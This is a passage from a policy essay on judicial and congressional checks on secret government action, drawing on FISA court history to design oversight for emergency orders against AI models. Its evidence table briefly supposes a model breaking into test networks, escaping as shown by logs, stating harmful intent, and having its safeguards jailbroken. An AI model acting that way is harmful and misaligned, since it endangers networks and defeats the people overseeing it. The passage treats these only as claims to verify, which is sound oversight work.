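Congress could therefore require a technical amicus for every secret search of an AI company, even when the search raised no new legal question. The amicus would need to see the evidence behind the government's account and be free to raise problems the judge had not identified. But the amicus could not ask the company's employees what had happened without revealing the search. A hearing after the government had copied the files would give the company a chance to correct mistakes.

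#### Finding independent experts

The four technologists in the current pool work at Obsidian Security, the SANS Institute, BlueVoyant and Kyrus, mainly in computer security and digital forensics. They might be well qualified to judge whether somebody had altered the logs in Case B. None of them works for an organization known mainly for developing or evaluating advanced AI, although they may know more about AI than their job titles indicate. Case A could require a narrower skill, such as judging whether a test realistically measures what a model can do.

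Many of the people with that skill work for the company under investigation or one of its competitors. A competitor's employee might benefit from a suspension and would see valuable secrets while reviewing it. Former employees often still own shares. University researchers may depend on AI companies for money or computing power. The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies. They would know the models well, but they would work for the government, which would be asking for the order.

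Security clearances further limit whom the court can choose, since checking a new person's background can take months. The court would need to recruit AI experts before an emergency and have them disclose their investments and recent employers. It could then choose someone without ties to the companies in a particular case, or appoint two experts whose conflicts differ. The court can already pay an amicus whatever rate it considers appropriate, but it might struggle to compete with AI companies' salaries, especially since the experts must also be available at night.

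## Whether the facts put to the judge are true

Nobody at the hearing speaks for the target, so the judge depends on officials to check their facts and to include the ones that weaken their case. If one of the Chicago engineer's four meetings was with somebody else of the same name, the hearing is unlikely to expose the mistake. In the best-documented failures, officials neither checked their facts nor included the ones that weakened their case, and the judges found out only when somebody told them.

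### Oaths and Woods files

The surveillance court's rules require an application to contain every material fact. The rules don't define "material", but FBI policy says it covers any fact relevant to probable cause. The policy also requires every factual statement to be "scrupulously accurate". Horowitz (2019), in *DOJ OIG FISA Report*, described these duties to a Senate committee when he was the Justice Department's inspector general, who investigates the department's own conduct.

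An official swears that the facts are true, and since 2001 the FBI has also had a checking routine known as the Woods procedures. A later report from the inspector general's office, DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), sets out the steps:

1. The agent handling the case collects a document to support each factual claim in the application. The collection is called a Woods file.
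2. If the application relies on an informant, the agent asks the FBI employee who manages that informant to confirm what it says about the informant's reliability.
3. The agent searches FBI records for any criminal investigation of the target and any past work by the target as an FBI informant.
4. The agent's supervisor compares the file with the application, and both of them sign a form.
5. FBI headquarters verifies any facts that are too sensitive for the agent's file.
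6. If the FBI wants to renew the surveillance, the agent checks all the old facts again.

For the engineer, the file might contain a surveillance report on each meeting and a computer record of each copied document. But a complete file doesn't guarantee a fair application, because it covers only the facts the agent chose to include. If an informant claims that the engineer sold secrets, the Woods procedures require the agent to document that the informant made the claim, but not to confirm it with a second source.

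### Errors in 75 applications

In September 2000 the government admitted to the court that about 75 applications, all related to major terrorist attacks on the United States, contained misstatements or left out material facts. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2002) described this in the opinion in which it tried to keep prosecutors from directing intelligence surveillance.

Almost all the errors concerned the "wall", the rules that restricted sharing intelligence with criminal investigators. The FBI director had wrongly certified that a target was not under criminal investigation. Agents had hidden that they were passing intelligence to prosecutors without permission. The FBI had also failed to disclose its earlier relationship with a target.

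The judges held a special meeting that November and decided to stop accepting inaccurate sworn statements from FBI agents, even if the mistakes were honest. They also barred one agent from swearing to applications. The following March, the government reported more misstatements. Applications had described separate intelligence and criminal squads, but all the agents were on one squad, and the supervisor who was supposed to screen the intelligence was running both investigations. The FBI introduced the Woods procedures a month later.

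These errors show how little the judges could find out for themselves. The Justice Department and the FBI had been investigating for more than a year when the court wrote that the cause "remains unexplained to the Court". The errors mostly concerned who could see the results of surveillance, so they don't show that the FBI was watching innocent people.

### The Carter Page applications

The FBI had been using the Woods procedures for 15 years when it applied in October 2016 to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. It suspected that Page was helping Russia interfere in that year's election. A different judge approved each of four applications, the original and three renewals, and the surveillance lasted about 11 months.

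Horowitz and his staff later reviewed more than a million documents and interviewed more than 100 witnesses. They found seven significant errors and omissions in the first application and a total of 17 by the last. Most concerned either Page's history or Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. A research firm had hired Steele to look into Trump's ties to Russia, and he had passed his reports to the FBI.

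#### What the judges didn't know about Page

Another US agency had approved Page as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. During that time he told the agency about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers, and one of its employees thought he had been candid. The FBI used some of those contacts as evidence that he was a Russian agent, without telling the judges that he had reported them to the US government.

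In September 2016, a Justice Department lawyer asked the FBI agent about any relationship between Page and another agency. The agent answered that it was old and outside the scope of the application, although the other agency had given the FBI the correct dates a month earlier. The FBI also quoted remarks by Page that seemed to support its theory, but left out his denials that he had met two powerful Russians named in Steele's reports.

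#### What they didn't know about Steele

The FBI's lawyers considered the evidence against Page a "close call" in August 2016. They went ahead with an application after receiving Steele's reports in September, and the applications relied entirely on those reports for the claim that Page was coordinating election activities with Russia.

To show that Steele was reliable, the FBI wrote that his past reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". The FBI employee who managed Steele would not have approved that description. Most of Steele's past reporting was uncorroborated, and prosecutors had never used any of it in court. The Woods procedures required the FBI to ask the employee to check the sentence, but nobody did.

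In January 2017 Steele's main source contradicted him in an FBI interview. For example, the source denied telling Steele the previous July that Page had met Igor Sechin, the chairman of a large Russian energy company. In the last two renewals the FBI mentioned the interview but wrote only that the source was "truthful and cooperative". A judge could easily have concluded that the source had backed Steele up.

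#### The altered email

By the spring of 2017 Page was telling reporters that he had helped US agencies in the past. The FBI supervisor who was due to swear to the final renewal wanted a definite answer on whether he had. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, received an email from the other agency indicating that it did have a relationship with Page. He inserted the words "not a source" and sent the altered email to the supervisor, who relied on it and signed. Clinesmith pleaded guilty in August 2020 to making a false statement, and in January 2021 a judge sentenced him to a year's probation and 400 hours of community service.

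#### Whether the errors changed the outcome

Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the surveillance, or that agents who helped prepare the applications had intentionally misled anyone. But he did not find the agents' explanations satisfactory. He declined to guess whether a judge with the full facts would have refused the applications. The Justice Department itself concluded that at least two of the four had lacked probable cause, according to DOJ OIG.

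More senior officials than usual read the first application before it went to the court. They missed the problems because they were reading what the FBI team had supplied. DOJ OIG (2023) repeated that the main cause was the team's failure to share all the relevant information with the department's lawyers. This is a reason to doubt that having several cabinet members sign an AI emergency order would make it more accurate.

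### An audit of 29 other applications

Horowitz's office then checked whether the Page case was unusual. Its auditors visited eight FBI field offices and selected 29 applications to watch or search Americans, all of which the court had approved in fiscal years 2015 through 2019. They compared the factual statements in each application with its Woods file.

The FBI had made 3,399 such applications in those years. The auditors chose a mix of terrorism and espionage cases instead of a random sample, so nobody can calculate an error rate for all 3,399 from their results.

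The office published its first findings in March 2020, while Congress was debating whether to renew some surveillance powers (Axios, *DOJ watchdog finds flaws in FISA process beyond Carter Page application*, 2020). The FBI couldn't find the original Woods files for four of the 29 applications. In three of those cases, it didn't know whether a file had ever existed. The auditors found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in all the other 25, which averaged about 20 problems each. The worst had about 65.

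Lawyers in the FBI's field offices then searched other records for the missing support. By the time DOJ OIG completed the audit in September 2021, the Justice Department had reported to the court 209 errors in the applications. In another 209 instances, the FBI had adequate support for a statement but had not put it in the Woods file. The FBI also found at least 183 missing or incomplete files, including the original four, in an inventory covering more than 7,000 applications.

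The auditors mainly blamed weak supervision. A supervisor was supposed to confirm that the file supported every fact, but usually the only sign of this review was a signature.

### Why few of the errors were "material"

The Justice Department classified only four of the 209 errors as material and told the court that none had undermined a finding of probable cause. In August 2020, with most of the review complete, the department said the errors were mostly minor and had not invalidated any surveillance (Gordon, 2020).

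| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The application differs from the source document | 93 | The FBI wrote that the target had returned from a country of concern; the document named a country on another continent |
| Wrong date | 42 | The FBI dated a review of records to November 2015 instead of July |
| Typing error | 38 | The FBI misquoted "I'll be ready" as "will be ready" |
| No document supports the statement | 17 | The FBI wrote that a source had heard something from the target's relative; the file did not mention the relative |
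| Wrong source | 15 | The FBI credited social media for information that came from an informant |
| Material error | 4 | The FBI wrote that the target supported an organization, but not that the remarks were meant to provoke the police |

The auditors and the department could both be right, because the auditors checked whether the FBI had followed its own rule about supporting every fact, while the department checked whether an error could have affected the judge's decision. Most of the many facts in an application are not decisive, so it can get a few dates wrong and still describe a real spy. The first 14 applications that the department reviewed contained about 2,651 factual statements, and it flagged 64 of them, or about 2.4%.

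The department's figures are less reassuring when counted by application, because the four material errors occurred in three of the 29 applications, or about one in ten. The department was also judging its own mistakes, and its first judgments were not always right. In 30 instances, FBI field staff denied an error but the department's lawyers later decided there was one. Staff at one office called a problem "subjective" and immaterial before the lawyers classified it as a material omission.

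The audit also could not measure the most serious failing in the Page case, the omission of important facts. The auditors compared what the FBI had written with what was in the file, and did not set out to look for what the FBI had left out. In May 2020 the department's lawyers began separate reviews of a sample of applications to look for such omissions.

### How the errors came to light

No judge discovered any of these problems by reading an application. In 2000 the government disclosed the errors itself. The errors in the Page applications came to light because the surveillance had become a national political controversy and an inspector general then spent many months reconstructing it. That investigation led to the audit of the other 29 applications.

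Even after the controversy began, the court did not immediately get accurate facts. In July 2018 the Justice Department defended Steele's reports in a letter to the court and cited the interview with his main source as further support. The department learned only later, from Horowitz's investigators, that the source had contradicted Steele.

A judge who has a week to consider an application can't repeat that kind of investigation. Most targets are much less famous than Page, so the public never hears about their cases and nobody demands an inquiry. The judge can ask questions, but even a careful judge may see no reason to doubt an application that is well written but incomplete.

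### What the court and Congress changed

In December 2019 the court ordered the government to explain how it would make FBI applications accurate and complete. The FBI proposed 12 changes to its forms, training and audits. An amicus the court appointed to assess the changes concluded in January 2020 that they were not enough.

The government then agreed to further changes. One, which took effect in July 2021, was to have field agents swear to the facts. Before that, a manager at FBI headquarters had normally done so, usually without detailed knowledge of the case.

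After the first audit results, the court also ordered the department to assess the errors in the 29 applications and report on the search for Woods files. In November 2020 the department told the court that the FBI had accounted for all its files. It didn't say how many had been missing or incomplete before field offices reassembled them. DOJ OIG thought the court could not properly assess the FBI's compliance from such vague information. The court still depended on the government's own reports to check the FBI's honesty.

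#### The 2024 accuracy rules

Congress went further when it required sworn facts and the disclosure of unfavorable information in 2024. U.S. Congress' *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024) includes several other rules that closely match the failures in the Page case:

- Officials may not rely on information that comes solely from a political organization, or from work it paid for, unless they name the organization, corroborate the information and explain how they did so. A similar rule covers news reports.
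- To renew surveillance of an American, officials must summarize the intelligence they have obtained so far or explain why they have obtained none.
- The attorney general must issue procedures for reviewing case files, so that applications about Americans are accurate and complete.
- The court must keep transcripts of its hearings.
- Someone who knowingly lies to the court under oath can go to prison for up to 10 years. An official who commits intentional misconduct in a case before the court faces at least suspension without pay or removal.

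The rule on political organizations might have stopped the Page applications, because the FBI had not corroborated any of Steele's specific allegations against him. The tougher penalties would probably have made less difference, because they apply to deliberate wrongdoing, which Horowitz could not establish for the agents. Officials also certify only to their "best knowledge" that a government lawyer has heard about any doubts, so the supervisor who received Clinesmith's altered email could have signed honestly.

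The published audits do not settle whether accuracy has improved. The 29 applications all predate the FBI's reforms. DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered in 2024, examined how the FBI searches communications the government has already collected under Section 702, rather than the accuracy of applications.

### Proof for an AI emergency order

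An application against an AI model would include technical claims that a judge might find even harder to check than an account of a spy's meetings. The table lists the most likely claims and the evidence that a Woods file for AI should contain.

| Claim | How it could be wrong or selective | What the file should contain |
|---|---|---|
| The model broke into a test network | Officials report only the successful attempts, or the network had weaker defenses than a real one | The results of every attempt; the exact version of the model, its instructions and tools; a description of the defenses |
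| Computer logs show that the model escaped or that someone hid evidence | The logs have gaps or wrong times, somebody edited them, or another program caused the activity | The original logs; a record of who handled them; a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes; the other explanations that investigators considered |
| The model stated that it intended to cause harm | It was playing a role or following a tester's suggestion, and its words may not predict its actions | The whole conversation; repeated trials with neutral instructions |
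| The model will probably help criminals carry out an attack | The prediction stretches test results too far, or ignores a new safeguard | Each step of the reasoning, with a range of probabilities; the views of experts who disagree; tests with current safeguards |
| Criminals have access to the model | An informant is mistaken, or a competitor has exaggerated a warning | The original warning; the source's record and interests; independent confirmation |
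| Only a full shutdown will work | Officials have not tried anything narrower | Tests of narrower measures, such as closing accounts; the company's answer, if officials can ask it |

Suppose evaluators test a model 200 times on a copy of a hospital network, and it breaks in four times. An official could write that the model "broke into the network four times". The statement is accurate, and the laboratory's report would support it, but the judge might react very differently after learning about the 196 failures.

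The missing number could also make the danger look smaller than it is. Four successes in 200 attempts is a success rate of 2%. If criminals could make 100 independent attempts at that rate, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. The judge would need to know how many attempts the evaluators made, how many the criminals could make, and whether a real hospital would notice and block the attempts after the first few.

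The Woods rule on informants would be a particularly poor model for technical warnings. Under that rule, an email from Amazon would have been enough to support the sentence "Amazon reports that people can get past Fable's safeguards", whether or not the jailbreak worked. For an AI order, officials should have to reproduce the jailbreak themselves or tell the judge that they had not.

Someone outside the team seeking the order should repeat the most important test. DOJ OIG recommended that the FBI consider independent checks of Woods files, because agents who believe in their own case may see support that isn't there. Repeating a test requires access to the model, which the company can provide in Case A. In Case B, the secret search, asking for access could alert the person under suspicion. In Case C, the US government may never have had a copy of the foreign model, so the judge might have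 to rely on intercepted messages and informants.

#### When there is no time for a full file

Officials might not be able to assemble all this evidence in an hour. For a first decision, they could instead swear to a short statement that separates what they have confirmed from what they are assuming and lists any contrary results. They would then have to complete the file before the judge decided whether the order should continue.

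The facts may also change quickly after the first decision. The FBI kept surveilling Page while it collected information that weakened its case. A company might fix a dangerous fault in its model within hours, so officials should have to report new test results to the judge immediately.

If officials notified Congress instead of seeking a judge's approval, they would still need to give accurate facts, because legislators also rely on what officials tell them. The covert action statute does not require a sworn statement of facts or a supporting file, but Congress could require both for a secret AI operation even if no judge had to approve it.

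An inspector general with technical staff should also check the evidence afterward. The auditors in 2020 could examine only a small fraction of the FBI's applications, but AI emergency orders would probably be rare enough to audit every one. The inspector general would need the original logs and a saved copy of the exact model version that officials tested. If an updated version behaved differently, the inspector general couldn't tell whether the officials had been wrong or the company had fixed the problem.

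## What approval rates show about independence

A judge may approve a bad application because officials were misleading or because the judge is reluctant to refuse the government. Critics of the surveillance court suspect reluctance, because its judges almost never deny a request. Conor Clarke's *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* (2014) reports that the judges denied 11 of the 33,900 requests federal agencies made from 1979 through 2012, an approval rate of 99.97%.

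The privacy group EPIC's yearly table, *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, lists no rejected applications before 2003, when the court turned down four. The judges also rarely modified requests. The Federal Bar Association (2016) counted 533 modifications in more than 35,000 requests through 2013, or about 1.5%. *No Longer a Neutral Magistrate* (2016), by former vice president Walter Mondale and two co-authors, criticized the court's work since September 11. More recently, some House Republicans have called the court a "rubber stamp", according to The Record.

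James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the court, rejected the label at a privacy conference in March 2026 and described how often the court makes agencies change their requests, according to MLex (2026). He has an interest in defending the court, but the figures since 2016 partly support him.

### Two counts of the same year

The Justice Department counts only final applications, which the government files after hearing the judge's response to a proposed version. The courts' administrators also count proposals the government dropped after learning that the judge would not approve them, and changes the judge required before the final filing.

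Suppose the FBI proposes to tap the Chicago engineer's phone and the engineer's sister's phone for 90 days. The two counts would treat the judge's response differently:

| What happens to the proposal | Courts' count | Justice Department's count |
|---|---|---|
| The judge sees no problem | Granted | Approved |
| The judge wants more evidence about the sister's phone, and the FBI adds it | Granted | Approved |
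| The judge will allow only 60 days, and the FBI files a final application for 60 | Modified | Approved |
| The judge won't allow the sister's phone, and the FBI removes it | Denied in part | Approved |
| The judge won't allow either phone, and the FBI gives up | Denied in full | Not counted |

In 2025 the court received 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. It granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, according to the Justice Department. The government filed 254 final applications, and 250 of them asked for electronic surveillance. The court approved at least some surveillance in all 250 and modified eight. Most of the year's changes therefore came before the government filed its final applications.

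Someone could honestly report any of these results for 2025:

| Measure | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final electronic surveillance applications that the court approved at least in part | 250 of 250 | 100% |
| Proposed applications that the court approved at least in part | 254 of 257 | 98.8% |
| Proposed applications that the court granted without a substantive change to the order | 157 of 257 | 61.1% |

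The lowest figure, 61%, is the most informative about how often judges intervene. The other 39% includes requests that the court granted with modifications as well as those it turned down. Under the rules of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, an order counts as modified if the judge adds a reporting requirement, shortens the surveillance, changes the description of a target or phone, or tightens the limits on keeping information about Americans. Some of these changes matter much more than others. The 61% includes applications that the government had to improve with additional facts, as long as the order stayed the same.

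### The figures since 2017

The courts' count gives a fairly steady picture for most of the past decade:

| Year | Proposed applications | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in part or in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,372 | 948 (69%) | 353 | 71 |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 830 (73%) | 245 | 67 |
| 2019 | 863 | 586 (68%) | 224 | 53 |
| 2020 | 489 | 334 (68%) | 121 | 34 |
| 2021 | 391 | 271 (69%) | 97 | 23 |
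| 2023 | 329 | 243 (74%) | 71 | 14 |
| 2024 | 308 | 228 (74%) | 64 | 15 |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 (61%) | 82 | 18 |

The figures for 2018 to 2021 come from EPIC. Its total for 2022 includes other kinds of request, so the table leaves that year out. In 2023 and 2024 one application was still pending at the end of the year.

Applications fell by 81% between 2017 and 2025, but the share that the court granted as proposed stayed between 68% and 74% until 2025, when it dropped to 61%. The drop could mean that judges had become stricter, that the accuracy rules Congress passed in 2024 had given the court's lawyers more to object to, or that one new legal question had affected many similar applications. The published totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

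In 2018 the change in counting misled some readers. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had rejected a record number of applications in 2017, 26 in full and 50 in part, compared with 21 in the roughly 40 years before Donald Trump became president. Those 76 covered every type of request, including some for business records. The older totals also mostly left out proposals the government had withdrawn after a warning. By its traditional method, the Department of Justice reported that the court denied none of the 1,349 final applications for surveillance and searches in 2017, in full or in part. EPIC thinks the true numbers of changes and refusals in earlier years were probably much higher than the government reported.

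### Why a strict court can approve nearly everything

Clarke argued that even a perfect count would be weak evidence of how strict the judges are, because the government chooses which requests to make. An application takes time, and losing one embarrasses lawyers who have to face the same judges again. After tens of thousands of requests, those lawyers also know roughly what the court will accept. When they are unsure, they can find out from the judge's response to the proposed application. They therefore have little reason to file a request that will fail.

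A small example shows how much this selection can hide. Suppose the FBI considers 100 wiretaps a year, with strong evidence for 60, moderate evidence for 25 and weak evidence for 15. A strict court approves only the strong cases, a lax court approves the strong and moderate ones, and a rubber-stamp court approves everything. Officials know which kind of court they face and file only the cases they expect to win, but they misjudge one case a year with the strict court and one with the lax court.

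| | Strict court | Lax court | Rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps the FBI considers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Applications it files | 61 | 86 | 100 |
| Applications the court approves | 60 | 85 | 100 |
| Approval rate | 98.4% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Wiretaps that never happen | 40 | 15 | 0 |

The strict court prevents 40 wiretaps and the rubber stamp prevents none, but their approval rates differ by less than two percentage points. This is because officials never apply for 39 of those 40 wiretaps.

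The rate would fall sharply if the lax court became strict without warning. The FBI would file 86 applications as usual, the court would approve 60, and the rate would be about 70%. A year later officials would have adjusted to the stricter standard, and the rate would return to 98.4% although the judges were still just as strict. A sudden fall in the approval rate may therefore show only that the judges have surprised the government.

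Clarke's argument doesn't show that the surveillance court is strict. It also assumes that officials screen out their weak cases. They failed to do this when they applied to watch Carter Page, and the judges approved those applications.

The argument would apply less well to a new court for AI emergencies. Officials would not yet know what its judges required, and the court might hear only three requests in a year. With so few cases, the approval rate would depend mostly on luck. A judge who was equally likely to approve or refuse each request would approve all three one time in eight.

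### The applications that changed after questions

In 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, Walton tried to answer the charge that the court was a rubber stamp by counting how often its informal work led to changes. From July through September, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters before it, either to the information the government provided or to the powers the court granted. He excluded corrections of typing errors and thought the three months were typical.

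The official statistics at the time did not include most of this. For all of 2013, they show that the court modified 34 of the 1,588 electronic surveillance applications, or about 2%.

Walton admitted that his count involved some judgment about whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the number was "practically useless" without knowing what the changes were. For example, making the FBI drop a target is a much bigger change than asking for an extra progress report.

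The same letter can also make the court look too close to the government. Walton wrote that the court's lawyers sometimes met with government lawyers two or three times a week, and KBIA (2013) suggested this could look like the two were working too closely together. A lawyer who helps the government repair a weak application may be protecting the target from a careless wiretap or helping the government obtain one it should not have. An outsider would need to compare the first draft with the final version to know which.

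### Ordinary wiretaps get through even more often

Judges refuse wiretap requests in criminal cases at least as rarely as the surveillance court refuses applications. Clarke found that judges approved 99.93% of the 50,419 wiretap requests that state and federal agencies made between 1968 and 2012. Walton cited figures for 2008 through 2012, when judges failed to authorize only five of 13,593 requests. That approval rate was slightly higher than the surveillance court's, even by the Justice Department's count, which includes only final applications to that court.

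Approval rates are also high for other one-sided requests. In the year ending in September 2008, federal judges approved 760 of 763 requests to search a place and tell the owner later. In Connecticut, judges eventually approved about 90% of one-sided requests for domestic abuse restraining orders between 2009 and 2013. That rate is lower, perhaps because applicants have less court experience than the FBI and because a judge can later hear from the other side.

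The surveillance court's approval rate is therefore normal for one-sided hearings. But judges might rubber-stamp ordinary wiretap applications too, as Clarke acknowledged. Criminal defendants can challenge a wiretap at trial more often than FISA targets can, which gives officials in criminal cases more reason to be careful from the start.

Clarke went too far when he used the similar approval rates to question whether judges' politics matter. He argued that if Republican appointees' deference explained the surveillance court's record, approval rates for ordinary wiretaps should vary with the judge's party, and he saw no sign that they did. But by his own reasoning, officials would bring different cases to a deferential judge than to a skeptical one, so the two judges could have the same approval rate.

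### Refusals that come with reasons

Outsiders can learn more from a written refusal than from an approval rate, because they can see what the government wanted and why the judge said no. The best recent example is the January 2025 opinion in which a judge refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique without probable cause for each facility.

This was a decision about the law, so the FBI could not fix the problem by correcting a date or adding a progress report. In March 2020 the court had approved a new kind of request under the same part of FISA, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A lawyer can compare the two opinions and judge whether the court had good reasons for treating the requests differently. The comparison is incomplete because the government removed details of the targets and the technology before publishing the opinions.

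The refusal is hard to find in the year's statistics. The Justice Department reported that the court approved at least some surveillance in every final application for electronic surveillance in 2025. The court may have approved other parts of the FBI's request, or the FBI may have applied in 2024, since the court decided one application from that year in 2025. ODNI published the opinion that July without explaining how officials had counted the refusal.

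A refusal can also matter less than it sounds. In February 2025, the court rejected the NSA and CIA's drug-trade rules on grounds that ODNI described as narrow. It otherwise found the program lawful and approved it two months later. The judge was independent enough to insist on a correction, but the decision is weak evidence that the court would stop a whole program the president considered essential.

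A judge can sometimes stop a request without writing an opinion. In 2017 the court told the government in three matters that it was considering appointing an amicus to address a new legal question. The government then changed or dropped each request, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. As a result, the public got no ruling on the legal questions. Officials may have wanted to avoid facing an opponent, or they may have wanted to avoid a delay.

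### Appeals mostly test whether the court was too strict

In most courts, reversals on appeal help show which judges favor one side. In the surveillance court, they are less likely to reveal a bias toward the government than a bias against it, because higher courts rarely review approvals. A judge who was far too lenient with the FBI could finish a seven-year term without a reversal.

The ruling that was reversed in 2002 is some evidence of the court's independence, because the judges limited prosecutors' role over the Justice Department's objections, even if they may have exceeded their powers in doing so. In 2003, the government did not appeal any of the court's four refusals. It may have accepted that the judges were right, or found another way to get what it needed.

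A court for AI emergencies would produce more balanced evidence if companies could appeal approvals of suspension orders. For example, if higher courts often overturned approvals but never refusals, that would suggest the first judges were giving the government too much benefit of the doubt. For secret searches, a higher court would have to review some approvals without waiting for an appeal.

### One person chooses the judges

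The chief justice chooses the judges of the surveillance court and the Court of Review, and nobody has to confirm the choices. A chief justice who trusted the executive branch on national security could fill both courts with judges who shared that trust.

In July 2013 the *New York Times* published figures, summarized by the Federation of American Scientists, that seemed to support this worry. Republican presidents had appointed 10 of the surveillance court's 11 members to the federal bench. Under earlier chief justices, Republican appointees had made up 66%. Half of Chief Justice John Roberts's choices had once worked for the federal government, compared with 39% of his predecessors'.

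These figures describe whom Roberts chose, but nobody has shown that his choices changed the court's decisions, a claim the *Times* attributed to the court's critics. Roberts departed from the pattern in 2015, when he chose two judges whom President Bill Clinton had nominated to the bench. The 2013 figures don't describe today's members, since the terms of all the judges who served then have ended.

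A judge's career is also a poor guide to individual decisions. The Bangor Daily News (2013) gave two examples from the judges' work in ordinary courts. Reggie Walton had worked on drug policy in the White House but later sentenced Vice President Dick Cheney's former chief of staff to 30 months in prison. John Bates, a former prosecutor in the Whitewater investigation of the Clintons, was appointed by President George W. Bush but struck down part of a law on military commissions. Neither ruling was about surveillance, and both judges had heard from two sides. TRAC's *The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, which compiled the judges' backgrounds, warned that secrecy made it extremely difficult to assess their work on the surveillance court.

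Some protections for the judges' independence don't depend on who picks them for the surveillance court. Federal judges have life tenure, so the president can't fire them for refusing an application. They can serve only one term on the surveillance court, so they have no reason to please the chief justice in the hope of reappointment.

In 2013, members of Congress proposed several other ways of choosing the judges. Adam Schiff, then in the House, wanted the president to nominate them and the Senate to confirm them. Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted to involve the chief judges of the regional appeals courts. Another bill would have let party leaders in Congress choose most of the members. Congress adopted none of these proposals.

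Schiff's method would make the selection more public, but it would let the president choose the judges who rule on the president's own requests. If party leaders chose, the court would include judges whom the opposition trusted, though each judge might look like a party's representative. Blumenthal's approach has the fewest drawbacks, because it would divide the choice among a dozen or so judges who have no stake in the requests. For AI emergencies, Congress could go further and have the court draw a judge by lot from a trained pool for each case, so that nobody could choose a judge to get a particular order.

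### Legislators are independent in a different way

The members of Congress who receive notice of covert action are elected rather than chosen by the president. The Gang of Eight always includes leaders of the opposition party, who have a political reason to look for mistakes. The surveillance court, however, is not guaranteed to include even one judge who is skeptical of the administration.

But legislators cannot use that independence to block covert action. They don't vote on a finding, so covert action has no approval rate. Members of the president's party may want to protect the president, and opposition members who discover a problem usually can't tell voters because the information is secret.

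In the spring of 2026, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Mark Warner, wanted the public to see a classified surveillance court opinion before the Senate debated renewing Section 702. In a letter to the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, they wrote that they expected its release within 15 days (The American Prospect, 2026). Although they agreed across party lines, they could only press the executive branch to finish its review, whereas a judge can withhold approval until the government provides what the judge wants.

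The few legislators who may attend the surveillance court's proceedings could still help assess how independent its judges are, because they could see whether a judge presses officials on weak points. The annual totals can't show this.

### What an AI emergency court should publish

The annual figures on the surveillance court from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts are a reasonable starting point for what a court for AI emergencies should report, but the new court should add measures that are harder to misread. It should start reporting with its first case, because critics still can't reconstruct most of what the surveillance court did in its early decades.

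| What to publish | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Every request, including drafts that officials withdrew | How often officials back down after hearing from a judge | Officials might sound out the court by phone before writing a draft |
| Requests that government lawyers rejected before going to court | Part of the selection that approval rates hide | The government would be counting its own decisions |
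| What officials asked for and what the judge allowed, such as the length of a suspension and how many users it affected | Whether changes were important | Officials might ask for too much so that the judge can appear to cut it back |
| How many actions began before a ruling, and how many of those the judge stopped | Whether judges are willing to refuse once an action has started | A judge may rule after the emergency has ended |
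| Hours from request to decision | Whether the court is fast enough, or suspiciously fast | Simple cases should take less time |
| Whether the company or an amicus took part, and what limits the judge set on their arguments | Whether anyone tested the government's case | An amicus may agree with the government for good reasons |
| Errors that officials or an inspector general found later | Whether approvals rested on true facts | Weak audits find few errors |

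Congress should require by law that these totals be public, because an agency that appears before a court should not control the court's public record. Until June 2025, the surveillance court's report for 2024 left the number of Section 702 requests blank because the executive branch considered it classified.

AI emergencies would produce few cases, so written opinions would matter more than approval rates. The judge should explain approvals as well as refusals and publish a redacted version of each opinion by a fixed date. Without a deadline, the public may not see an opinion until the debate is nearly over. The opinion that Cotton and Warner wanted was from March 2026, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026), and it reportedly described violations by the agencies whose powers the Senate was about to reconsider.

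The court would have little reason to delay reporting an open order to suspend a model, because the company already knows about it. But if the court reported a single secret search of an AI company during the previous month, an employee who was hiding evidence might guess where it had happened. The court could therefore report secret searches after the investigation ended, or after a fixed period unless a judge extended that period.

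Congress could also test the judges' decisions directly. Each year, a few retired judges with security clearances could decide a sample of cases again from the original files, without knowing how the court had ruled. If they regularly refused requests the court had approved, the court would have a problem that no approval rate would reveal. The retired judges would still be reading the government's version of the facts, so an inspector general would need to check the evidence separately.

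## How both checks performed on the same secret programs

Most secret programs face only one of the two checks, so the checks are hard to compare directly. Three surveillance programs since 2001 are exceptions, because judges and legislators both learned a good deal about them before the public did. A fourth case, the secret sale of American weapons to Iran in 1985 and 1986, shows how notice to Congress worked when no judge took part in the decision.

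### The warrantless program of 2001 to 2007

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept international calls and emails without a court order if it suspected that one of the people involved had links to al-Qaeda. The agency also began collecting records of Americans' phone calls and internet use in bulk. FISA required court orders for much of this, but the administration argued that the president could act without them in wartime. Bush renewed the program every few weeks.

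Later that month the administration told the leaders of the two intelligence committees about the program. For the next four years only a few legislators knew, and they could not discuss it with most other members or with their own lawyers. The covert action law allows such restricted notice in extraordinary circumstances. But the program was intelligence gathering, not covert action, so it is doubtful that the exception applied.

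Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended a briefing on July 17, 2003, and handwrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney the same day. He said he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult anyone who was. He kept a sealed copy of the letter as proof that he had objected, and the program continued.

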